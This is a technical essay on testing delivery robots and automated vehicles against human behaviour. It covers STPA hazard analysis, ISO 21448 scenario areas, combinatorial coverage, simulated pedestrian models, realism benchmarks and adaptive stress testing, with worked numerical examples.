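The last step is to explain the entries. The robot might stop across her path because its software predicted that she would keep to the other side, or that she could step off the kerb as a walker would. Its designers might have assumed that a stationary robot is harmless wherever it stands. She might speed up because the last robot she met moved out of her way. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* lists poor feedback, a wrong mental model and faulty instructions as common reasons for an operator's unsafe actions. A bystander has usually had no instructions, so she has to rely on what the robot shows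 her.

One test that follows from this has the robot move to the same side as the woman and then stop. Suppose she is travelling at 2 metres per second (about 4.5 mph), takes one second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. She covers 2 metres while reacting and 1 metre while braking. If the robot stops across her path less than 3 metres ahead, she hits it. A tester who counted only collisions with a moving robot would record a pass, so the pass rule has to include where the robot stops. The test also has to be closed-loop, because the side the robot chooses depends on which side she chooses.

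This example draws on the West Hollywood collision, so it does not show that STPA would have predicted that collision. STPA also gives no probabilities, because it assumes the worst case by design, and it can produce more scenarios than anyone can test. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of the method, examined only one hazard and still reported many loss scenarios, because STPA distinguishes many types of cause.

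STPA transfers easily to other machines because it needs only controllers, commands and feedback. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) uses it to examine what could go wrong when a robot hands medicine to a patient, focusing on the patient's actions. In an MIT thesis, France (2017) added a model of human behaviour to STPA and compared four versions of an automatic parking system. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) adds psychological harm from encounters with automated vehicles to the list of losses. A test that records only contact would miss this harm.

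### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers road vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. The designers may have specified the wrong behaviour, or the sensors and software may not be good enough for the task. ISO calls either weakness a functional insufficiency. It leads to hazardous behaviour only when something in the scenario, which ISO calls the triggering condition, activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The functional insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

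A weakness inside the machine may be hard to see, but a tester can stage a condition that exposes it. For a delivery robot, this might be a wheelchair user moving to the same side as the robot where the pavement narrows.

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
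| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, summarises the goal as proving that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. A developer can work through the known unsafe scenarios one at a time but cannot do this for the unknown ones, so the evidence for those has to be statistical, such as a long run without hazardous behaviour.

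Whether a scenario counts as known depends on whose knowledge the developer considers. A developer that asks only its engineers may put a scenario in Area 3, as unknown, when its test drivers already know about it. Uber's test drivers, for example, knew that people crossed between junctions.

Software can also move scenarios out of Area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that generates layouts with clutter, blocked views and narrow passages, and runs a machine's navigation software through them in a simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the program labels the layout Area 3, although strictly the layout belongs in Area 2 once someone knows about the hazard. Such a program can find dangerous arrangements only of things it can describe, so it will not find a hazard involving a guide dog if its descriptions don't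 include dogs.

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, so it does not cover a robot on the pavement. But its four areas and the idea of a triggering condition do not depend on roads.

### Misuse by people who are not users

ISO defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, and expects developers to consider any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse can help cause the hazardous behaviour, so it counts as a possible triggering condition. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway system in town, where it does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without causing the behaviour, as when a passenger unbuckles the seat belt in a car that is driving itself.

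Research on misuse often concerns drivers. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel et al., 2025), for example, follows ISO's method to derive a scenario in which a driver misuses the system while changing lanes on a motorway. An unsupervised machine has no driver, so the behaviours left to test are those of passengers and bystanders. The draft of the ISO standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), listed foreseeable misuse as a cause of hazardous events without specifying whose misuse it meant. The published version adds "by the user or by other road participants".

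"Misuse" is still a poor word for what bystanders do. A wheelchair user who speeds up to get past a robot is not using it, and going round an obstacle is ordinary behaviour. Some people online accused Chaney of hitting the robot on purpose. Whether that is true hardly matters to a tester, because the next person may make the same movement innocently.

ISO's draft excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, such as fooling a steering-wheel sensor with a substitute hand. Bystanders' behaviour is harder to classify. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance published by the University of York, cite a poll indicating that human drivers will "bully" automated vehicles because they expect the vehicles to be cautious and keep to the rules. Someone who cuts in front of a driverless car because it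 will brake acts deliberately but means no harm, yet may injure a passenger or a cyclist behind the car. Developers should test for this behaviour whether or not it counts as abuse.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products generally, relies more on prompts. It requires a safety case instead of a fixed set of tests, and lists many things a developer may have overlooked. The developer has to argue that the machine copes with vulnerable people, such as children and people with disabilities, and with people who break rules or behave unusually. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) names UL 4600 and ISO 21448 as the well-known standards for judging coverage. Two developers could still answer the same prompt with very different tests, so a reader of the safety case needs to see the test scenarios as well as the argument.

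### Measuring coverage

Scenario coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios, or of combinations of conditions, that the tests include. Suppose the tester of the delivery robot chooses five factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Free width of the pavement | 1.2, 1.5, 2 or 3 metres |
| Person | Walker, wheelchair user, scooter user, person with a white cane |
| Person's first move | Keeps going, stops, changes side, speeds up to pass |
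| Robot's speed | 1, 2, 3 or 4 mph |
| Surroundings | Clear, parked bicycle, dropped kerb, crowd |

Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations. A tester who can't run them all may instead test every pair of values from different factors, so that, for example, each kind of person appears with each width and each width with each speed. Any two factors have 16 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them, so this takes at least 16 tests.

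Sixteen tests are also enough. The tester draws a grid with the four widths as rows and the four kinds of person as columns, so each cell is one test. The tester then fills the cells with values of the remaining three factors so that every value appears once in each row and each column, and any two values from different factors share exactly one cell. Mathematicians call such arrangements orthogonal Latin squares.

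A list of 16 tests can miss a danger that depends on three values at once. Any three factors have 64 combinations, so the list can include only a quarter of them. For example, a scooter user might speed up to pass where the pavement is 1.2 metres wide. The list is certain to include a scooter user at that width and a scooter user who speeds up, but there is only a one in four chance that a single test combines all three.

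| Tests, if well chosen | Pairs covered | Three-way | Four-way | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, coverage arguments in automated driving usually consider one, two or at most three factors at a time. That is reasonable for faults that one or two values can trigger, but the collision in West Hollywood required four factors: a scooter, a robot that swerved into its path, a rider who tried to get past and a sudden stop.

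Every percentage in the table also depends on which values the tester chose. If the four kinds of person were all adults on foot, 1,024 tests would give 100% coverage without including any wheelchair users. Adding wheelchair users as a fifth kind would raise the number of combinations to 1,280, and the same tests would cover only 80% of them. This gives a developer who reports only the percentage a reason not to add more kinds of people.

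### Recent attempts to measure it

Testers can rely less on their own judgement by comparing their list of behaviours with recordings of real traffic. Mühlenstädt and Bause turned traffic scenes into graphs in which each point is a road user and each line means that one is ahead of, behind, beside or coming towards another. They looked for 18 common patterns in 17,000 scenes recorded in six American cities and in 2,050 scenes they generated with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

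| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Vehicle ahead pulls out of the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

The simulation had too many examples of the easy case and almost none of one harder case. A fairly random script produced this traffic, so the simulations companies use are not necessarily as poor. Still, the result shows that thousands of simulated scenes can leave out a situation that occurs in one of every twelve real scenes. The 18 patterns accounted for only 62% of the road users in the data, so a developer who filled every gap in the table would still have missed much of the recorded behaviour.

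Labelling recordings by hand is slow. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) worked with 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles and 68 types of conflict from a large study of human drivers. They trained an image-and-text model to label the scenes, then trained a much smaller model to imitate it using data that the vehicle's software had already computed. The small model takes 7.3 seconds per scene, while a person takes 10 to 15 minutes. For all 90,000 scenes, that is about 180 hours of computing instead of at least 15,000 hours of human work.

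The small model scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the true conflicts it found. However, the reference labels came mostly from an automatic tool designed by experts, so the score measures agreement with that tool more than with human judgement. The model also missed about a fifth of the conflicts, which matters if those are the rare ones.

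A third group of researchers starts from the machine's tasks. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with the conditions in which the vehicle operates, and each combination becomes a family of scenarios with its own pass criteria. Using the scheme to measure coverage in a fleet's recordings remains future work.

Unrealistic simulated pedestrians can also produce high coverage. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian beside a straight 99-metre road. He called a test "interesting" if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian per test, 3.8% of tests were interesting when the pedestrian moved at random, compared with 16.0% when it had learned by trial and error. Yet the random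 pedestrian covered by far the widest range of actions, because it wandered in ways that real people do not. Part of this difference in coverage arose because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which left successful pedestrians less time for other actions. Even so, a developer who tried only to maximise coverage would have chosen the random pedestrian, which produced the fewest interesting tests.

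### Who is missing from the lists

Mühlenstädt and Bause's graphs can include pedestrians, but their 18 patterns consist only of vehicles in lanes. The 68 types of conflict that Yildiz and colleagues scored are all between vehicles, so none covers the child who ran out from behind an SUV in Santa Monica. Franco-Vivo simulates six kinds of pedestrian, but they differ only in how they decide to move, and none represents a child or a wheelchair user. A company's own list may well be better than these research tools, but a developer who adopted any of the three would have the same gaps.

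For disabled people, the evidence consists mainly of interviews and reported incidents, which show kinds of encounter but not how often they occur. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes a delivery robot that blocked a dropped kerb and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the street. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), blind and partially sighted people worried that a robot would break their cane, or that a guide dog not trained to deal with robots might walk into one. They were more worried about drones, which a cane cannot detect, and all of them wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. A tester could turn each of these worries into a scenario, including some that few engineers would think of unprompted, such as the one with the guide dog.

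*Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) used data from delivery robots and found that people walk steadily and directly on wide, empty pavements, but more hesitantly and variably on narrow, crowded ones. People are therefore hardest to predict where a robot has the least room for a mistake. The robots also took up space on the pavement, so part of the hesitation may have been a reaction to them.

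Children need their own entries in the scenario list because a parked car can hide them completely and they may run or fall without warning. If the list treats a police officer directing traffic as an ordinary pedestrian, the tests will check whether a car avoids the officer but not whether it obeys. An STPA diagram should place the officer above the car, as a controller whose commands the car should usually follow, much as air traffic control is placed above a flight crew. The analyst would then ask what happens if the car misses the officer's signal, if the signal contradicts a green light, or if the person waving has no authority. Pavement robots need similar scenarios for emergency crews, since another Serve robot blocked a fire engine in Hollywood within days of Chaney's collision.

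Asking the people concerned is cheaper than most of these methods. Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. Such a council would be most useful before the hazard analysis, when its members can still change the list of losses.

### The objection that no list is complete

On 31 August 2026, several delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that, according to their operator, Coco, an error made them all reroute at once as they left their station. A list of encounters between one robot and one person would not include this, however many people it covered. Critics can keep producing examples like this, and they conclude that passing every test on a list is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can list every situation a robot might meet.

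ISO never intended the list to be the whole safety argument. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor the system in use. Automatic search can add scenarios that no engineer thought of. But the statistical evidence can go out of date as people adapt to the machines, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider inevitable.

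Another reply, from STPA, is that hazards are far fewer than their causes. Leveson and Thomas suggest that an analyst with more than about seven to ten hazards should group them. The hazard "the robot leaves less free width than a wheelchair needs" covers every reason a pavement might become blocked, including reasons nobody has imagined. A tester can check how the robot behaves whenever the free width is too small, without knowing the cause.

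That reply holds only if the analyst has drawn the system's boundary correctly. In Chicago, each robot might have left enough room on its own. The hazard would have appeared only in an analysis of the whole fleet.

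## Simulating people who react to the machine

It is dangerous to use real people to test how a car handles a pedestrian who turns and runs back, so testers often use a simulated person, a computer model of human behaviour, in a virtual test. For the test to be closed-loop, the model has to respond to the machine. It should also respond roughly as people would, because otherwise the tester may find failures that would never happen on the street or miss ones that would.

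### One step of the simulation

When a person and a machine react to each other, each one's path depends on the other's, which seems to leave nowhere to start. A simulator solves this by dividing time into short steps, in which each party responds only to what the other has done so far. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which sets out the rules of a public benchmark for simulated road users, expresses this as a product over the steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

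probability of an encounter = product over t of [probability of the car's move at t, given everything before t] × [probability of everyone else's moves at t, given everything before t]

The car's software supplies the first factor and the simulated people supply the second. Because the two are separate, a developer can test a new release of the software against the same simulated people.

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second, a woman is at the kerb, and each simulation step lasts 0.1 seconds.

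1. The machine acts. The software brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so the car slows to 9.7 metres per second and moves forward by just under a metre.
2. The simulated woman perceives. The model estimates the car's new distance and speed, with some error.
3. She decides. Based on those estimates, the model chooses between waiting and walking.
4. She moves. If she is walking at 1.2 metres per second, the simulator moves her forward by 12 centimetres.
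5. The machine senses the change. The simulator gives the software her new position, either directly or as artificial sensor data, and the next step begins.

A ten-second encounter takes 100 simulation steps, so small errors can build up. If a simulated pedestrian sets off half a second before a real one would, the car may brake earlier, which gives the pedestrian more reason to keep walking. The simulated encounter may then end safely when a real one would not.

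### Four kinds of simulated person

| Kind | What determines the movement | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | What a real person once did near another car | The tested car behaves differently from the recorded one |
| Scripted rules | A destination, a speed and a few instructions | People respond to something the rules leave out |
| Learned from traffic data | Patterns in recorded traffic | The situation is rare in the recordings |
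| Perception and decision | Assumed limits of eyesight and movement, and assumed preferences | The assumptions are wrong |

A replayed pedestrian, like the one in the recording of the Tempe crash that Uber reused, stops being realistic once the tested car behaves differently from the recorded one. Suppose a woman in a recording waited for a car to pass and then crossed behind it. In the test, the car stops to let her cross, but she still waits as long as she did in the recording. After a few seconds the car moves off, just as she steps out. The test shows a near miss, although a real woman would probably have crossed while the car was stationary.

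*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scripted pedestrian in the CARLA simulator. The tester sets a destination and a maximum speed, and the simulator moves the pedestrian along a path with some simple avoidance of nearby objects. The pedestrian does not decide when to cross or predict where the car is going. The script takes little computation and is easy to repeat, which suits a test of whether the car detects a person at all.

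Models learned from traffic data continue a scene as recorded road users did in similar scenes. The simulated road users react to the machine, and their actions vary far more than scripted ones. But Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, point out that such models do not explain why a person moves, may perform poorly outside their training data, and learn from datasets that mostly lack critical situations.

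Simulated road users can also get worse when somebody else's software drives the car, as happens in a test. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) let their learned model control every vehicle in a scene, including the one that would normally be under test, and the simulated traffic spent 5.9% of the time off the road. When an independent planning program drove that one vehicle, the figure rose to about 13%. Their model still did much better than an earlier one, Nexus, whose road users collided with the independently driven car about three times as often.

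A tester may also want a particular kind of road user, such as a cautious one, and pure imitation gives no direct way to specify one. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, added separate controls for safety, speed, acceleration and staying on the road. In an early version, the control meant to slow road users worked mainly by bringing 76% of them nearly to a stop. That version scored six times as high as the final one, in which road users kept 95% of their recorded speed, so choosing by score alone would have meant choosing the wrong version.

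The fourth kind of model predicts what a person will do from what they can see, how quickly they can move and what they want. It can simulate reactions to situations that no recording contains, and it is the easiest kind to adapt to other machines. People's eyesight and speed limits are the same whether a car or a delivery robot is approaching. A learned model, by contrast, needs recordings of people near that kind of machine, and few exist for a new one. The preferences in the model would need changing, since few people fear a delivery robot as much as a car. For a care robot, the model would also need to include the person's balance, grip and response to being pushed, which pedestrian models leave out.

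### Why people step out in front of the faster car

A car's time to arrival is its distance divided by its speed. A car 30 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second and another 45 metres away travelling at 15 metres per second both arrive in three seconds. Someone who walks at 1.3 metres per second needs about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, so they would have about 0.3 seconds to spare in front of either car. A pedestrian who judged by time alone would treat the two cars alike.

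Researchers call the decision to cross before an approaching vehicle gap acceptance. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Petzoldt in which participants, 53 in one experiment and 44 in another, accepted shorter gaps when the vehicle was faster. They also estimated that faster vehicles would take longer to arrive, and speed mattered less to their decisions once Petzoldt took those estimates into account. They apparently accepted the shorter gaps because they thought they had more time, rather than out of recklessness.

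*Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect of speed with 60 people and 4,270 trials in a walk-in simulator, with cars at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The experiment that Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues analysed had only 20 people, who wore virtual reality headsets, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057 and 0.077 at the two longer arrival times).

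Tian and colleagues explain the effect by how quickly the car's image grows in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width w, speed v and distance Z, the growth rate of the angle it fills is:

growth rate = w × v / (Z² + w²/4)

The image of a car 1.95 metres wide grows at 0.022 radians per second in the slower case and 0.014 in the faster case. If both cars arrive in T seconds, Z = v × T, and the formula reduces to roughly w / (v × T²). The faster car's image therefore grows more slowly, which makes the car look less threatening.

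Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this behaviour, which others have called a bias, may be a sensible adaptation to poor information. In their model, a pedestrian judges distance by how far below the horizon the car appears. From an eye height of 1.6 metres, that angle is 3.1 degrees for a car 30 metres away and 2.0 degrees for one 45 metres away. An error of half a degree can make the first car seem 4.2 metres closer than it is, and the second 8.9 metres closer. When the researchers gave a simulated pedestrian this noisy eyesight and rewarded it for crossing quickly and safely, it reproduced the effect of speed.

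The effect matters to testers because the faster car is more dangerous. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, the slower one needs 7 metres to stop and the faster one 16. A scripted pedestrian who accepts any gap longer than 3.5 seconds would wait for both cars, so the tests would include too few pedestrians stepping out in front of fast cars.

The effect can reverse when the car brakes to let someone cross. In the headset experiment, when the car started 2.3 seconds away, people set off earlier in front of the slower car. They also set off earlier when a car stopped eight metres short of them rather than four.

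### A pedestrian trained by reward

Both of those models concern the decision to start crossing. In September 2026, Wang, Ebel and colleagues, a team led from Aalto University in Finland, described a simulated pedestrian that can also change its decision partway across the road. Their paper, *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, models crossings on busy multi-lane roads.

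The pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. The model adds random error to the angle from which she judges their distance. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements over time, estimates each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration from these readings. She also knows how long she has been crossing, which lane she is in and how far she has to go.

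Every 0.3 seconds, the simulated pedestrian chooses one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. When she chooses a new action, her movement changes after a random delay averaging 0.35 seconds. If a car starts braking just after one of her decisions, about 0.65 seconds can pass before she responds. At 50 km/h, the car covers roughly nine metres in that time.

No one programmed rules for when she should cross. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The main rewards were:

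| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaches the other side | +40 |
| Makes progress across the road | up to +5 in total |
| A vehicle hits her | −120 |
| Comes within 3 metres of a vehicle without contact | −3 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Runs | −0.5 |
| Steps back | −0.1 |

The simulated pedestrian trained on marked crosswalks in the CARLA driving simulator, among 35 to 45 vehicles with target speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. The researchers stopped the vehicles from yielding to pedestrians so that the simulated pedestrian could not rely on them to do so. The vehicles obeyed traffic lights, but the pedestrian could not see the lights.

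The team then looked for ten behaviours known from research on real pedestrians. It used 6,000 simulated crossings to check for those that occur in ordinary traffic and controlled trials for the rest. In heavier traffic, the simulated pedestrian hesitated more and was more likely to turn back or cross one lane at a time. It was also more likely to accept long gaps than short ones and, when arrival times were equal, to cross in front of the faster car. None of these behaviours had its own reward, so the results are good evidence that they can follow from limited eyesight, slow reactions and a wish to get across.

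The evidence for impatience is weaker. The team presented the same gap repeatedly and showed that the cumulative share of trials in which the pedestrian had accepted it rose with waiting time. But a cumulative share can never fall, and this one would rise even if the chance of accepting each gap stayed the same. With a constant chance of 10%, about 65% of pedestrians would have crossed by the tenth gap. Among Tian and colleagues' participants, acceptance of successive three-second gaps in one sequence fell from 27.9% to 10.5% and then 8.1%, perhaps partly because the bolder people had already crossed.

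The team also compared her with CARLA's standard pedestrian in the same traffic.

| Pedestrian and setting | Crossed safely | Did not cross | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, training map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New model, unfamiliar map | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New model, after extra training on that map | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| CARLA's standard pedestrian | not given here | not given here | 23.3% |

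The new pedestrian collides about a third as often as the standard one, but its 7.5% collision rate is still far higher than a real person's. At that rate, someone who crossed twice a day would be hit about once a week. The unyielding traffic and the invisible traffic lights explain part of this, and the rewards may explain more. The pedestrian loses 2 points by waiting ten seconds and 160 by being hit instead of arriving. On those two terms alone, it should accept up to an extra 1.25% chance of a collision to save ten seconds, which hardly any real pedestrian would do.

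A lower collision rate would not prove that the simulated pedestrian was more human, because a pedestrian who never left the kerb would have no collisions. The comparison with people mostly concerns the direction of each effect, and the exact crossing times differ. The simulated pedestrian also keeps to marked crosswalks and meets traffic alone, so it could not represent the woman in Tempe who crossed between junctions. Wang, Ebel and colleagues leave differences in age and mobility to future work.

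### Replacing a scripted pedestrian with a human-like one

The September paper did not test any automated driving system, but Wang, Dogar and colleagues had done so in January with a different human-like pedestrian, called COMMOTIONS, which combines models of eyesight, decision-making and movement. Its settings can represent different individuals, and each individual's behavior also varies between runs.

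They tested this pedestrian and CARLA's scripted one with two driving programs, CARLA's own simple controller and Autoware, a complete open-source driving system. In every run, a car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h while a single pedestrian started two metres back from the kerb. The pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 320 runs. For the human-like pedestrian, they split each set of 20 runs among five individuals, with four runs each.

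| Result | Scripted pedestrian | Human-like pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Several, mostly at 10 and 14 seconds | None |
| Crossing before the car | No clear trend with time | About 10% at 6 seconds, nearly 100% at 18 |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s² by CARLA's controller | Over 80% of runs at 6 seconds | Under 20% at every timing |

The crossing pattern is the best evidence that the replacement made the test more realistic, since real people also cross more often when they have more time. The absence of collisions is harder to interpret because CARLA's controller does not actively yield to pedestrians and only makes an emergency stop when something comes within a set distance. The human-like pedestrian stayed out of the car's way, so a tester who counted only collisions might have passed a car that does not actively yield. In addition, 80 runs without a collision are compatible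 with a true collision rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

The researchers then sampled 100 human-like individuals and searched for the timing that brought each one closest to the car. They measured closeness as the time between one party passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. This gap fell below 1.5 seconds, the study's safety threshold, for eight individuals, and only in some of their runs.

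Finally, they adjusted the distance at which CARLA's controller makes its emergency stop, using a different set of pedestrians each time. One set came from an adversarial model whose pedestrians are scripted to dash out, freeze or turn back.

| Pedestrians used for the adjustment | Shortest time between car and pedestrian | Runs with hard braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
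| Human-like, the eight close encounters | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Human-like, chosen at random | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Adversarial | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Adjusting the car to the adversarial pedestrian kept every encounter above the threshold, but the car braked so early that it lost five times as much time as when it was adjusted to the eight close encounters. Unrealistic pedestrians can therefore lead to a worse car as well as a misleading test. However, the comparison somewhat favours the second row, because the researchers scored all four settings on the same 100 encounters, including the eight used for that row's adjustment, and new individuals would have made the trial fairer.

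### How researchers score realism

The 2023 Waymo benchmark scores whole traffic scenes, whereas the pedestrian studies check one behaviour at a time. An entrant's program receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, then simulates the cars, cyclists and pedestrians for the next eight seconds, 32 times. The recording shows only one of many possible outcomes, so Waymo calculates how probable that outcome is based on the 32 simulations.

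Suppose a recorded pedestrian had no collision, but her simulated counterpart collides in two of the 32 simulated futures. The collision measure is then about 30/32, or 0.94. Waymo makes similar calculations for other features, such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users and position on the road, then combines ten measures into a weighted average.

Lu and colleagues report a score of 0.3985 for a simulation in which everyone continues at the same velocity, and 0.8330 for the recording itself. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' own result is the best in their 2026 comparison, at 0.7865, and the next three are within 0.0008 of it. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for the rule-based traffic simulator SUMO on the 2024 version of the benchmark, which had slightly different measures. According to Waymo's *Challenges*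 page, there is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

The best learned models thus close about 89% of the gap between constant velocity and the recording. Closing the rest probably would not make them more human. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found that, in 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. She argues that nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, because the data come from ordinary driving. She then scored an imaginary driver who copied the recorded people exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

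A high realism score does not guarantee few collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than models that scored lower. Some developers also train on the score itself. The traffic model in *RLFTSim* (2026) receives it as a reward, so an improvement may partly reflect a better fit to Waymo's formula.

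### Why a good average says little about dangerous moments

Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a near collision, and a model scores 0.79 on every other scene but zero on that one. Its average falls by about 0.0008, which is the difference between first and fourth place in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' comparison. A tester choosing between those models could not tell from the scores which one handles near collisions properly.

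Waymo's simulation benchmark leaves some dangerous moments out of its score. It measures time to collision only for vehicles, so that measure does not check how pedestrians behave as a car approaches. The simulation also omits anyone who enters the scene after it starts, such as a child hidden behind a parked SUV whom the recording car had not yet detected. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds that the benchmark scores only a selected group of road users, and proposes counting collisions and other abnormal events among all moving road users.

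More data of the same kind would not fully solve the problem, because crowds that behave differently can have the same average. Two simulated crowds could each step out dangerously in 1% of encounters. In the first, everyone watches the traffic but misjudges one gap in 100. In the second, one person in 100 never looks, and the others never make a mistake. A pedestrian from the first crowd may see the car coming and jump back, but only the car can prevent a collision with someone who never looks.

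The simulated Aalto pedestrian belongs to the first group. It checks the traffic every 0.3 seconds, while a real person reading a phone may not look up for several seconds. Cornelisse recommends scoring safety separately from human-likeness, taking timing into account, and comparing simulated road users with people on specific behaviours such as yielding and gap acceptance. This would be more informative than one overall score, but researchers would still need evidence of what people do in the last second before a collision, and ordinary traffic recordings contain very little of it.

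## Searching for human behaviour that makes the machine fail

People in a realistic simulation rarely get hurt, so a tester learns nothing from most runs about how the machine fails. Suppose a driverless car injures someone once in a million encounters. If a tester simulates random encounters, with each kind as frequent as it is on the street, a million runs will produce one injury on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. At one second per run, a million runs take a computer about eleven and a half days.

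Measuring the failure rate takes far longer. The relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures in the sample, so an error of about 3% requires 1,000 failures. Getting that many takes a billion runs, or 32 years of computing, nearly all of it spent simulating people who cross the road safely.

Two methods avoid most of this waste. Adaptive stress testing is a failure search, an automatic search for human behaviour and conditions under which the machine causes harm. It looks for the most probable failure. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour frequent in the simulation, then calculates how often the resulting failures would occur in real life.

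### The most probable path to a failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the failure that requires the least unusual behaviour. It does so because almost any vehicle can crash if the people around it behave badly enough. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

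Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the person's actions at each step of the simulation, and s₁, s₂ and so on the situations in which the person takes them. A model of human behaviour supplies p(x | s), the probability of an action in a given situation. The objective is:

maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the encounter ends in a failure

A learning program searches for this sequence by trial and error:

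1. It resets the simulator to the start of the encounter.
2. It chooses an action for the simulated person.
3. The simulator carries out the action, lets the machine respond, and returns the probability of the action and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is a failure or time runs out.
5. It adds up its reward, shifts towards choices that earned more, and starts again.

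The reward for each action is log p(x | s). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a higher total means a more probable sequence. If the encounter ends in a failure, the program also receives a bonus, R. Otherwise it loses d, the distance by which the machine missed the person, so a near miss reduces the reward less than a wide one.

Suppose that a woman on a crossing makes four decisions, and that each time she keeps walking with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.08 or turns back with probability 0.02. With R = 100, three of her possible sequences might score as follows:

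| Her actions | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks, walks, walks, walks | 0.656 | −0.42 | Car misses her by 3 metres | −3.42 |
| Walks, walks, stops, walks | 0.058 | −2.84 | Collision | 97.16 |
| Walks, turns back, turns back, walks | 0.0003 | −8.03 | Collision | 91.97 |

The program would return the second sequence, which is 180 times as probable as the third. An engineer would learn that the car cannot handle someone who hesitates halfway, but not how often the car hits people, because the search does not estimate a collision rate.

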